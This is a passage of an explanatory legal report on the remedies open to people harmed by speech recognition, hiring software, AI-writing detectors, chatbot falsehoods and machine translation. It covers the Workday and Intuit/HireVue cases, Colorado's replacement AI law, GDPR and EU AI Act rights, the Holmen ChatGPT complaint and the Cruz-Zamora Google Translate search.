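The best-known measurements of racial disparities in speech recognition date from 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The systems made an average of 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Developers have since replaced those systems, so a claimant would need new tests.

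A 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues found that several speech recognition systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting half of these speakers' words wrong on average (cited in the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*, 2025). In 2025, the Australian legal researcher Natalie Sheard wrote that one vendor of hiring software had reported an error rate below 10% for American English speakers but between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers, with the highest rate for people from China. The vendor's figures are especially useful to a claimant because they concern software that employers use for hiring and are hard for the vendor to dispute.

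Language models can also penalise a dialect even when they receive every word correctly. Hofmann and colleagues showed this in 2024 by asking models what they associated with the writers of texts in African American English and standard American English. The models matched the African American English texts with less prestigious jobs. In 2025 Bui and colleagues ran a similar test with seven German dialects. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative adjectives and made biased decisions about them. Labelling someone as a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing the model dialect text did. Many of those speakers, such as Bavarians, would face the same legal problem as the woman in Stuttgart.

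These numbers don't show how many applicants pass. Twenty transcription errors may not change an applicant's score if they all fall on words like "the", but a single error reduced the nurse's experience to a year. An expert therefore has to show that the errors lower scores and that people are denied jobs because of the lower scores, which usually requires the employer's or vendor's data.

People also adapt to bad software, which can hide the problem. Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 19 African American Language speakers in 2021, many of whom described correcting transcripts, typing instead of speaking, or changing how they talked. One said that "you have to alter your voice to make it more white sounding". An applicant who does this in an automated interview may get an accurate transcript, but no error rate will show the extra effort. If the transcript is still wrong, she can't correct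 it because she never sees it.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

A disabled applicant can bring a claim without relying on group statistics. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, even one person because of a disability, unless the employer can justify them. It also requires reasonable accommodations, which are adjustments that let a disabled person compete. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) relies on both rules in its complaint for D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports that the ACLU filed claims with state and federal agencies in March 2025.

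According to the complaint, D.K. had worked seasonally for the financial software company Intuit since 2019, earning bonuses and a promotion. One of her early performance scores was oddly low because the software that checked whether she followed a script on customer calls did not recognise all of her words. Intuit moved her to text chats instead of correcting the measurement. After the 2023 tax season, she warned the head of the company's accessibility team that HireVue, the video interview platform Intuit used, might exclude disabled applicants.

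In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for a more senior job, which required a HireVue interview. She asked for human captioning. Intuit told her that the platform had subtitles, but when she began she couldn't find a way to turn them on and had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions. The assessment took about three hours. Intuit rejected her in August, and in September she received a feedback email advising her to "practice active listening".

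The theory about speech recognition is plausible but based on inference. The ACLU cites studies of other systems, and D.K. concluded from the email's return address and generic wording that HireVue's software had written the feedback. HireVue has said that Intuit did not use its AI-based assessment in her interview. If so, the argument that software misheard her and marked her down loses most of its basis. The captioning claim would still stand, because it depends only on what she asked for and what Intuit provided. Intuit denies the allegations and says it offers reasonable accommodations to all applicants, according to ASE's *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants*. Neither agency has announced a decision.

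The complaint is also against HireVue, on the claim that the company acted as an employment agency, as Intuit's agent and as an indirect employer. A vendor's liability is the main issue in a much larger case too.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. His CV listed Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer people like those already employed. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

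Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, although the company had never considered employing him. Title VII and the age discrimination statute also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their traditional role to Workday by letting its software recommend or reject candidates. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes her ruling on agents partly to a wish to avoid loopholes. That concern seems sensible, because otherwise an employer could hand the first round of rejections to a company that no applicant could sue. The theory also lets applicants rejected by many employers bring one case against the company that supplied the software to all of them.

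On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide *collective*, a group action that people must choose to join, for applicants aged 40 and over. When Workday objected to the collective's potential size, Lin wrote in her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), she found the members "alike in the central way that matters" because they were all challenging the same system of sorting and ranking.

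Workday then argued that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims over age. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had agreed. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, partly because she was persuaded by the long-standing interpretation of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page). A later appeal could still remove the age claims.

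More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective. Its arguments, set out in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how hard it is to prove what hiring software did to a particular person:

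- Members must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI, and the company says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority.
- Each employer decides whether to switch on the disputed features, and its own recruiters decide whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday supplied did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
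- Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

The similarity of the plaintiffs' accounts is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because people join a lawsuit about rejection after employers reject them, and their accounts would be similar whether or not the software was biased. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with the features on and off. The missing age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, who need a measured disparity. It also makes Workday's statement that its tools aren't trained to identify age or race less reassuring, because a tool can disadvantage a group without identifying it.

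The court is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants could still sue individually, but each would have to work out which of their applications the software had scored, and most have no way of knowing.

Job applicants in California are suing Eightfold AI, alleging that it compiled reports on them without their knowledge and ranked their "likelihood of success". They are relying on consumer reporting law, as Sergio Ramirez did when he sued TransUnion, so they do not have to prove that the rankings were biased.

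### Students accused by AI-writing detectors

At universities, the most common dispute of this kind begins after admission, when a detector labels a student's work as AI-written. Many detectors have relied on how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose likely words, but people writing in a second language often do too.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and all seven mislabelled the same 18. They made far fewer mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share labelled as AI-generated fell to about 12%.

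This evidence is often overstated. The essays were short, and the companies have since changed their detectors. In 2024 Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and found no bias against non-native writers. The bias therefore depends on how a developer builds a detector, so an accused student needs results for the detector the university used. Even an unbiased detector makes mistakes. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023 after calculating that a false-positive rate of 1% would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers in a year.

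Students in the United States have a weaker discrimination claim than job applicants. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by race or national origin in federally funded education, but the Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. A student who can prove that a detector flags twice as many Chinese students as Americans can't bring a disparate impact claim under Title VI. In the EU, a student could argue indirect ethnic discrimination and use the rule that can shift the burden of proof to the university.

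Students in the United States therefore tend to argue that the university broke its own rules or decided without evidence. In early 2026 a New York court found that Adelphi University had no rational basis for punishing Orion Newby, whose essay Turnitin had flagged, and ordered it to clear his record. Thierry Rignol, a French-born student on Yale's executive MBA programme, sued in 2025 over a one-year suspension that followed a detector's result on his exam. His claims include discrimination against non-native English speakers. Newby's case suggests that the procedural argument is more promising, at least when a university relies on little except the detector. A cleared record may be worth more to a student than a modest payment, but it doesn't reimburse legal fees or make up for a lost year.

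### The federal withdrawal

The EEOC has secured money for people rejected by screening software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants. The agency had alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this by applying twice with different birth dates and being offered an interview only when she gave the later one. The claim alleged intentional discrimination under an explicit rule, so it avoided the problems of proof that Mobley faces. None of the other hiring claims described here has produced a known payment.

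The EEOC's help is now much harder to get in disparate impact cases. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in his case, citing its guidance on AI in hiring, but it later deleted that guidance. In September 2025 it moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations, which weakened the main alternative for students who cannot sue.

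An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves. But they have lost the EEOC as a free investigator with the power to demand an employer's data, which is a serious setback when the claim depends on pass rates that only the employer or vendor has. The change could also affect *Mobley*, because Judge Lin gave weight to the EEOC's interpretation that applicants can bring age claims. Workday would have a stronger appeal if the agency abandoned that interpretation.

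### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, the Justice Department joined the lawsuit in April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*). The new law mainly concerns notices and consumer rights (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

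The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas including jobs, education, housing and credit. A company must give notice that it uses one. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was, what part the system played, and how to request details such as the system's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data used. The person can also correct false data and ask for a review by a human who has authority to change the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

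This would be a real improvement for an applicant like the nurse. In Denver she would learn that the clinic had used software in deciding to reject her, and she could have "one year" corrected to eleven. But the right to correction excludes scores and predictions, so she could demand a human review but not a new score. The law also exempts tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, translate or present information for human review. If the software only produced a transcript, and a manager read "one year" and turned her down, the clinic could argue that the exemption applied, and she might have none of these rights.

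She could not sue over a missing notice or a refused review, because only the state attorney general can enforce those rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimated need for an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

People would have to seek any compensation under existing law, such as Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act. The new law confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable in those cases and divides fault between them according to their relative responsibility. It creates no new right to collect the full amount from either one. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

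The law also voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for another company's part in the discrimination. This would protect the recruiter with six employees if it had bought a tool designed for hiring. It does not protect deployers who use a system in a way its developer never intended, if the developer has met its own duties to supply information. It therefore might not help if the recruiter had used ChatGPT under OpenAI's consumer terms, which prohibit using it to make employment decisions about people.

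## What do data protection law and the EU AI Act offer someone who never agreed to the system?

Colorado's new rights to notice, correction and human review resemble rights that people in Europe have had since 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. One advantage of the European rights is that a rejected applicant can go to court to enforce them and claim money without waiting for a public official to act.

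### Why the GDPR covers non-users

The GDPR gives rights to the *data subject*, the person the information is about. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so it includes false statements as well as true ones. The person does not need to have an account, have bought anything or be an EU citizen, so a migrant has the same rights as a paying customer.

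Data protection duties fall mainly on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A clinic that runs interviews through transcription software is normally the controller of the transcripts, and a search company is the controller of what its system writes about people. American companies that offer services in Europe have the same duties. Someone who never signed up has not accepted an arbitration clause or a $100 cap on liability, and she can sue in her own country's courts.

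The GDPR gives no rights to companies, the dead, or communities as such. The Munich publishers, as companies, therefore could not have used it against Google. A private individual who asks a chatbot about a neighbour out of curiosity is exempt from the GDPR, but the company running the chatbot is not.

The nurse in Vilnius with the faulty transcript could use several of these rights:

| Right | What she could ask the clinic for |
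|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | The recording, the transcript and the program's assessment of her |
| Correction (Article 16) | "Eleven years" in place of "one year" |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion of her file once the clinic has no lawful reason to keep it |
| Human review (Article 22) | A person who reconsiders the rejection |
| Compensation (Article 82) | Her lost salary, and money for distress |

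The clinic has to answer requests free of charge, usually within a month. The interview very likely counts as personal data, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments do. She would be wise to ask for copies before asking for deletion, since the faulty transcript is her best evidence. A correction will probably come too late to get her the job.

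### Decisions that no human makes

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may take them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm produce a score and another act on it. A woman in Germany was refused a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighted her data. It argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the other firm "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would not have to explain the score to her, and the lender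 could not do so because it did not know how the score was calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor of hiring software if recruiters routinely follow its rankings. In *Mobley*, Workday argues that employers' recruiters decide whom to reject. In Europe that argument would work only if the recruiters exercised their own judgement, and the applicant would need some evidence of how they used the rankings.

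A second ruling settled what a company has to explain. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found her financially unreliable. Dun & Bradstreet refused to explain the result, arguing in part that the method was a trade secret. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, points out in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation has to be detailed enough for the person to use her other rights.

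A company can't just hand over a complex formula. The Court suggested that it might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

That suggestion suits language models well. Nobody can say exactly why a model gave a transcript a low score, but the clinic can change "one year" to "eleven years", run the program again and see whether the nurse passes. If scores vary from run to run, the clinic would have to repeat the test several times.

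### What Article 82 pays for

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from a breach of the regulation a right to compensation. In the leading case, Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm to estimate the political sympathies of the country's residents. One man was insulted by its estimate that he had a strong affinity with a particular party, and he asked for €1,000 in compensation, though the postal service had not passed the estimate to anyone else.

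In May 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that claimants must prove damage and a causal link, not just a breach, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any threshold of seriousness. It left national courts to set the amount of compensation under their own rules, provided that it covers the damage in full.

In December 2023 the Court accepted that fear of data misuse can count as damage, and held that a controller is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. It added in January 2024 that a purely hypothetical risk isn't enough, and in October 2024 that an apology can sometimes be full compensation. In September 2025 it ruled on a case in which a German bank had sent details of a job applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person. It held that feelings such as worry and annoyance can qualify as damage if the claimant proves them and shows that the breach caused them.

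The most important recent ruling for affected non-users is *Russmedia*, from December 2025. Someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian website saying that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The Court held that the website's operator was also a controller, should have checked such a sensitive advertisement before publishing it, and could not use the EU's exemption for hosting other people's content to avoid its GDPR duties. A search company that writes the false statement itself would find it even harder to use that exemption against a GDPR claim.

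The sums for non-material damage are small:

| What happened | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers harvested and leaked a Facebook user's data | German Federal Court of Justice, 2024 | About €100 suggested |
| A European Commission website sent a visitor's IP address to Meta in the US | EU General Court, 2025 | €400, under a parallel law for EU bodies |
| A university looked up a job applicant online and used what it found without telling him | German Federal Labour Court, 2025 | €1,000 |
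| A company answered a former employee's access request late | German Federal Labour Court, 2025 | Nothing, after a lower court had awarded €10,000 |
| The false advertisement in *Russmedia* | Romanian courts | €7,000 at first, overturned on appeal before the case went to the Court of Justice |

The university's search most closely resembles the case of the woman in Leeds, whose letting agent read a false AI summary about her. Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU, so she could make a similar claim.

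She could claim her £1,000 in extra rent on top of any compensation for distress, because Article 82 covers material damage and does not exclude pure economic loss. This may be the most valuable part of the GDPR for people harmed by language technology. Under it, the nurse could in principle recover the €14,400 in lost salary that the EU's product liability rules exclude. If several organisations are responsible for the same unlawful processing, they are jointly and severally liable to the claimant.

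She would still have to prove a breach. The GDPR requires controllers to take "every reasonable step" to keep data accurate, so one transcription error might not be a breach. But the controller has to demonstrate that it complied, and a clinic that let software reject people without a human check would probably have breached Article 22 as well. She would also have to show that she would have got the job. Courts have mostly awarded money for distress under Article 82, so a claim for half a year's salary would be unusual.

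### ChatGPT and Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year sentence. He has never been accused of any crime. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, according to the complaint that the Austrian campaign group noyb (2025) filed for him with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. He told the BBC (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*) that he was most scared that somebody might read the story and believe it.

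Holmen asked ChatGPT the question himself, but he would have the same rights if a neighbour had asked it. He also doesn't have to prove that anyone else saw the answer, which would be a serious obstacle in a defamation claim.

He had first complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. noyb then asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about him, and restrict its use of his data during the investigation. noyb also suggested a fine but did not ask for damages, which a person normally has to claim in court.

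Much of the complaint is about which regulator should handle it. The authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment usually leads. noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was mainly a sales operation with no real control over the model, and accused the company of seeking protection through the Irish regulator's inaction. The argument seems to have failed, since noyb's case page lists the Irish Data Protection Commission as lead authority by 30 June 2025. The case was still pending about ten months after filing, and no decision has been reported since.

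The complaint is also hard to verify. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that its journalists failed to reproduce the story with ChatGPT and four other systems. They noted that earlier messages in the same chat could have influenced the answer. noyb replied that ChatGPT's memory function was off and that other accounts could produce the story too, but had not shared evidence of this. OpenAI's records could resolve most of the doubt, and a regulator can demand them.

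### Why correcting a model is hard

ChatGPT probably had no entry about Holmen that could be corrected the way a credit file can. A language model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. When asked about an unfamiliar name, it can produce plausible text that has no source. The murder story may not have appeared in any training document. If so, deleting documents about Holmen and retraining the model at great expense might not have stopped the model from producing it.

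OpenAI has other options, each with a weakness:

- **Blocking a name:** a filter stops the answer before it reaches the reader. It also hides true information, and it affects everyone who shares the name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a fairly common name.
- **Fine-tuning:** the developer trains the model further on correct examples, as noyb requested. The model may then answer "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" correctly but still go wrong when somebody asks in other words or another language.
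- **Web search:** the system looks up current pages before it answers. This helps when those pages are accurate, but Google's Overviews about Ashley MacIsaac and the Munich publishers show that a system can misread or combine them.

OpenAI has said it can block information for certain prompts but cannot correct it, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Newer versions of ChatGPT no longer repeat the Holmen story. According to the complaint, web search may have reduced the risk, but the original conversation still exists.

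Regulators also disagree about whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in 2024 that it does not, because the model stores only numerical relationships between fragments of words. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, said that it depends on the model. If Hamburg is right, Holmen could demand accurate output but not changes to the model. That would matter little to him, because his complaint is about what readers see. OpenAI probably cannot rely solely on its warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes, because a task force of the Board concluded in 2024 that such notices do not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

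### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mainly regulates the companies that build and use AI systems. It gives affected people only two rights.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer of an AI system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person has this right when the deployer made a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

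The annex covers uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It does not cover a private landlord who reads a search summary. Transcription software might fall outside it too, because the Act exempts some tools that perform only a narrow procedural task. The program that screened the nurse out is much more likely to be covered.

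Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first. For this reason, an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions how much the article adds, but it concludes that the article can still be useful. The article's main advantage is that it also covers decisions in which a human took part. If a recruiter read the nurse's transcript alongside the program's score and then rejected her, the clinic could deny that the decision was solely automated, but it might still owe her an explanation under Article 86.

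The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *AI omnibus*, a package meant to simplify the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 86 unchanged, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the regulation postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A deployer can therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list that already exists. The deployer's argument seems stronger, so most people should not count on Article 86 before the end of 2027.

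Some people will have to wait longer, because systems already in use by that date stay outside the high-risk regime unless their design changes significantly, and further copies of the same model share the exemption. A recruiter could buy a screening tool in 2029 and owe no explanation under Article 86 if the vendor first sold it in 2026 and never redesigned it. Vendors of tools built on language models will find it harder to keep the exemption because they update their tools so often. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

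### The AI Act's right to complain

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces the Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the complainant does not appear to need to have a personal interest or to have suffered damage. This makes a complaint easier to bring than almost any other action available to non-users.

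Under the AI Act, the authority must take complaints into account in its work, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, but the article gives the complainant no right to a decision. The GDPR offers more, because someone whose complaint goes unanswered for three months can take the regulator to court.

Until the high-risk rules start, people can complain about breaches of the Act's bans, its duties for general-purpose models and most of its transparency rules, which Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists as enforceable. A job candidate could complain now about software that infers her emotions from her voice, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. She could not yet complain under the Act that a screening tool was inaccurate with her accent.

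She might also struggle to find out where to complain. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page listed contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisional. Germany, France and Poland were missing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the omnibus became law, listed the same eight.

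Neither article provides for damages. When the Commission's AI Office fines a company under its new powers, the money goes to the EU budget. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the return of the AI liability directive, a proposal the Commission withdrew in 2025, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. That is a weak reply to people seeking compensation, since the Act gives them no right to it.

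### Proposed changes to the GDPR

A second package, the *Digital Omnibus*, would amend the GDPR itself, but it is not law. In July, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that it still had to go through the legislative process, and in October members of the European Parliament were still debating amendments.

The Commission's original proposal would have weakened Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into something closer to a permission. A company could have treated an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That could have removed the clearest breach in the nurse's case. The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Rejected applicants often make access requests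 to gather evidence, so this change could take away their only way to see how they were assessed.

National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have since dropped the change to Article 22 from their draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They also removed a narrower definition of personal data, which might have reduced the information people could obtain.

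Another threat appeared in September, when a draft from the Irish presidency of the Council leaked. According to noyb's news item *AI*, the draft would presume that companies have a "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI, including data about people who were never their customers. The campaign group calls this "digital expropriation". The draft would make it much harder for non-users to object to the use of their data. It should weaken a complaint like Holmen's less, because companies permitted to use data must still keep it accurate.

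Supporters of the package say it resolves real uncertainty. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that the AI provisions settle questions the European Data Protection Board had deliberately left open, and complains that regulators have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything". A developer that cannot tell whether its model contains personal data has a reasonable grievance, but legislators could answer that question without making it easier for employers to reject people automatically.

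### Do these rights produce anything except paper?

BEUC considers the right to an explanation essential to every other remedy, because people cannot contest a decision they do not understand. Without an explanation of the credit check, for example, the Austrian woman could not tell whether Dun & Bradstreet had made a mistake, had relied on something irrelevant or had simply judged her a bad risk. No American applicant suing Workday has a comparable right to see how the software scored them.

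The opposing view is that the GDPR produces letters, reports and fines but hardly any money for the people affected. The Austrian woman's dispute also supports that view, since she needed more than six years to establish her right to an explanation of why she was refused a €10-a-month contract. Holmen has received neither a decision nor any compensation, and the false story seems to have disappeared because OpenAI updated its product, not because a regulator required it to.

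Norway's case against Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, shows how long a regulator can take. It began in 2020 with a complaint by noyb about data from the dating app Grindr, and ended in October 2026 with a fine of €8.6 million, according to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine* that the case took 2,453 days, including 1,702 with no recorded step. The Norwegian data protection authority reduced the fine because of its own delay. At that pace, Holmen would get a decision in December 2031.

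Xandr may be an extreme example, but delay is common. Of the 890 cases on noyb's website in October 2026, 408 were pending. The Irish regulator handling Holmen's complaint received 45% more contacts from the public in 2025 than in 2024, partly because people now use language models to write their complaints, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*.

noyb's work has led to €2 billion in fines, none of which compensates the people whose data was misused. noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!* describes collective claims for compensation as the group's main new approach to enforcement. That is a telling choice for an organisation that has relied so heavily on complaints to regulators.

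Someone who wants a false statement removed should probably still start with a free complaint, and someone who wants money should go to court. Based on awards so far, Holmen could expect hundreds or perhaps a few thousand euros, unless he can show that he lost work because of the story or that it reached people he knows. The nurse has more reason to sue. A free access request could get her the recording and the transcript, which are most of the evidence she needs to claim €14,400.

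## What recourse is there when the state relies on machine translation or transcription?

The nurse in Vilnius could apply to another clinic, but people dealing with the state rarely have an alternative. A driver can't choose which officer stops him, an asylum seeker has one interior ministry to persuade, and a family that needs food assistance usually has one office to ask. Refusing to take part is risky, because an asylum seeker who won't attend an interview may lose her claim. Many people also don't know that software is translating or summarising their words, so they have no chance to object.

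### Arrested for "good morning"

On 15 October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, a West Bank settlement, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Gizmodo. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the police took the post as a threat.

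No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, as Magid reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (2017). The police discovered the mistake while questioning the man and released him after several hours. Neither account mentions compensation.

His innocence was easy to prove because the original post still existed and any Arabic speaker could read it. Errors in asylum cases are harder to trace. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* describes a woman who said that "mi jefe" had abused her. The words literally mean "my boss", but she was using them colloquially for her father. Software translated them literally. She was initially refused asylum and won it only after human translators helped her. *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, also from Respond, attributes the rejection of at least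 one Afghan refugee to translation errors in Pashto and Dari.

These accounts come from an organisation of human translators, and outsiders can't easily check them because asylum files are confidential. It also matters who used the software. The group helped a Brazilian man whose application an AI app had mistranslated while he was in detention in California, and an official could reply that he had submitted the errors himself. But ProPublica found in 2019 that the US government was directing immigration officials to use Google Translate to vet refugees' social media, according to The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023).

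### A search on a Kansas highway

The best-documented case began at about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, when Trooper Ryan Wolting of the Kansas Highway Patrol stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora over a suspended car registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the translations on the screen.

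Wolting gave him a warning, said "Adios", and then asked more questions. He testified that he typed "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?", pointed to his eyes and then to the car, and heard Cruz-Zamora agree. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

American police can search without a warrant if the person consents, but the government must prove that the consent was clear and voluntary. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, Judge Carlos Murguia of the US District Court for the District of Kansas ruled in June 2018 that it had not. Google had translated the request to search the car as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which it translated back into English as "Can I find the car?" An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. The patrol car's camera had recorded his answers, but nobody had kept the typed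 questions or their translations, so the judge could not tell what Cruz-Zamora had agreed to.

The government argued that Wolting had relied on the translation in good faith. Judge Murguia answered that software might be reasonable for asking someone's name or destination, but not for obtaining consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when there were better options. Wolting admitted that a live interpreter would have been more reliable, and said he hadn't known he could use one. Murguia excluded the drugs from evidence.

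In 2017 a federal judge in Texas accepted an officer's reliance on Google Translate for almost the same question. But that officer had also asked in English, and the driver responded by opening the boot, which showed that he understood. Cruz-Zamora had only stood at the roadside where Wolting told him to stand.

The missing record helped Cruz-Zamora because the government had the burden of proof. An asylum seeker has to prove her own case, so a missing record is more likely to hurt her.

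Excluding evidence is also a narrow remedy. It does not help an innocent driver, because the police find nothing to exclude. It is little help to most migrants facing deportation, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the exclusionary rule generally does not apply in those proceedings.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews in Britain

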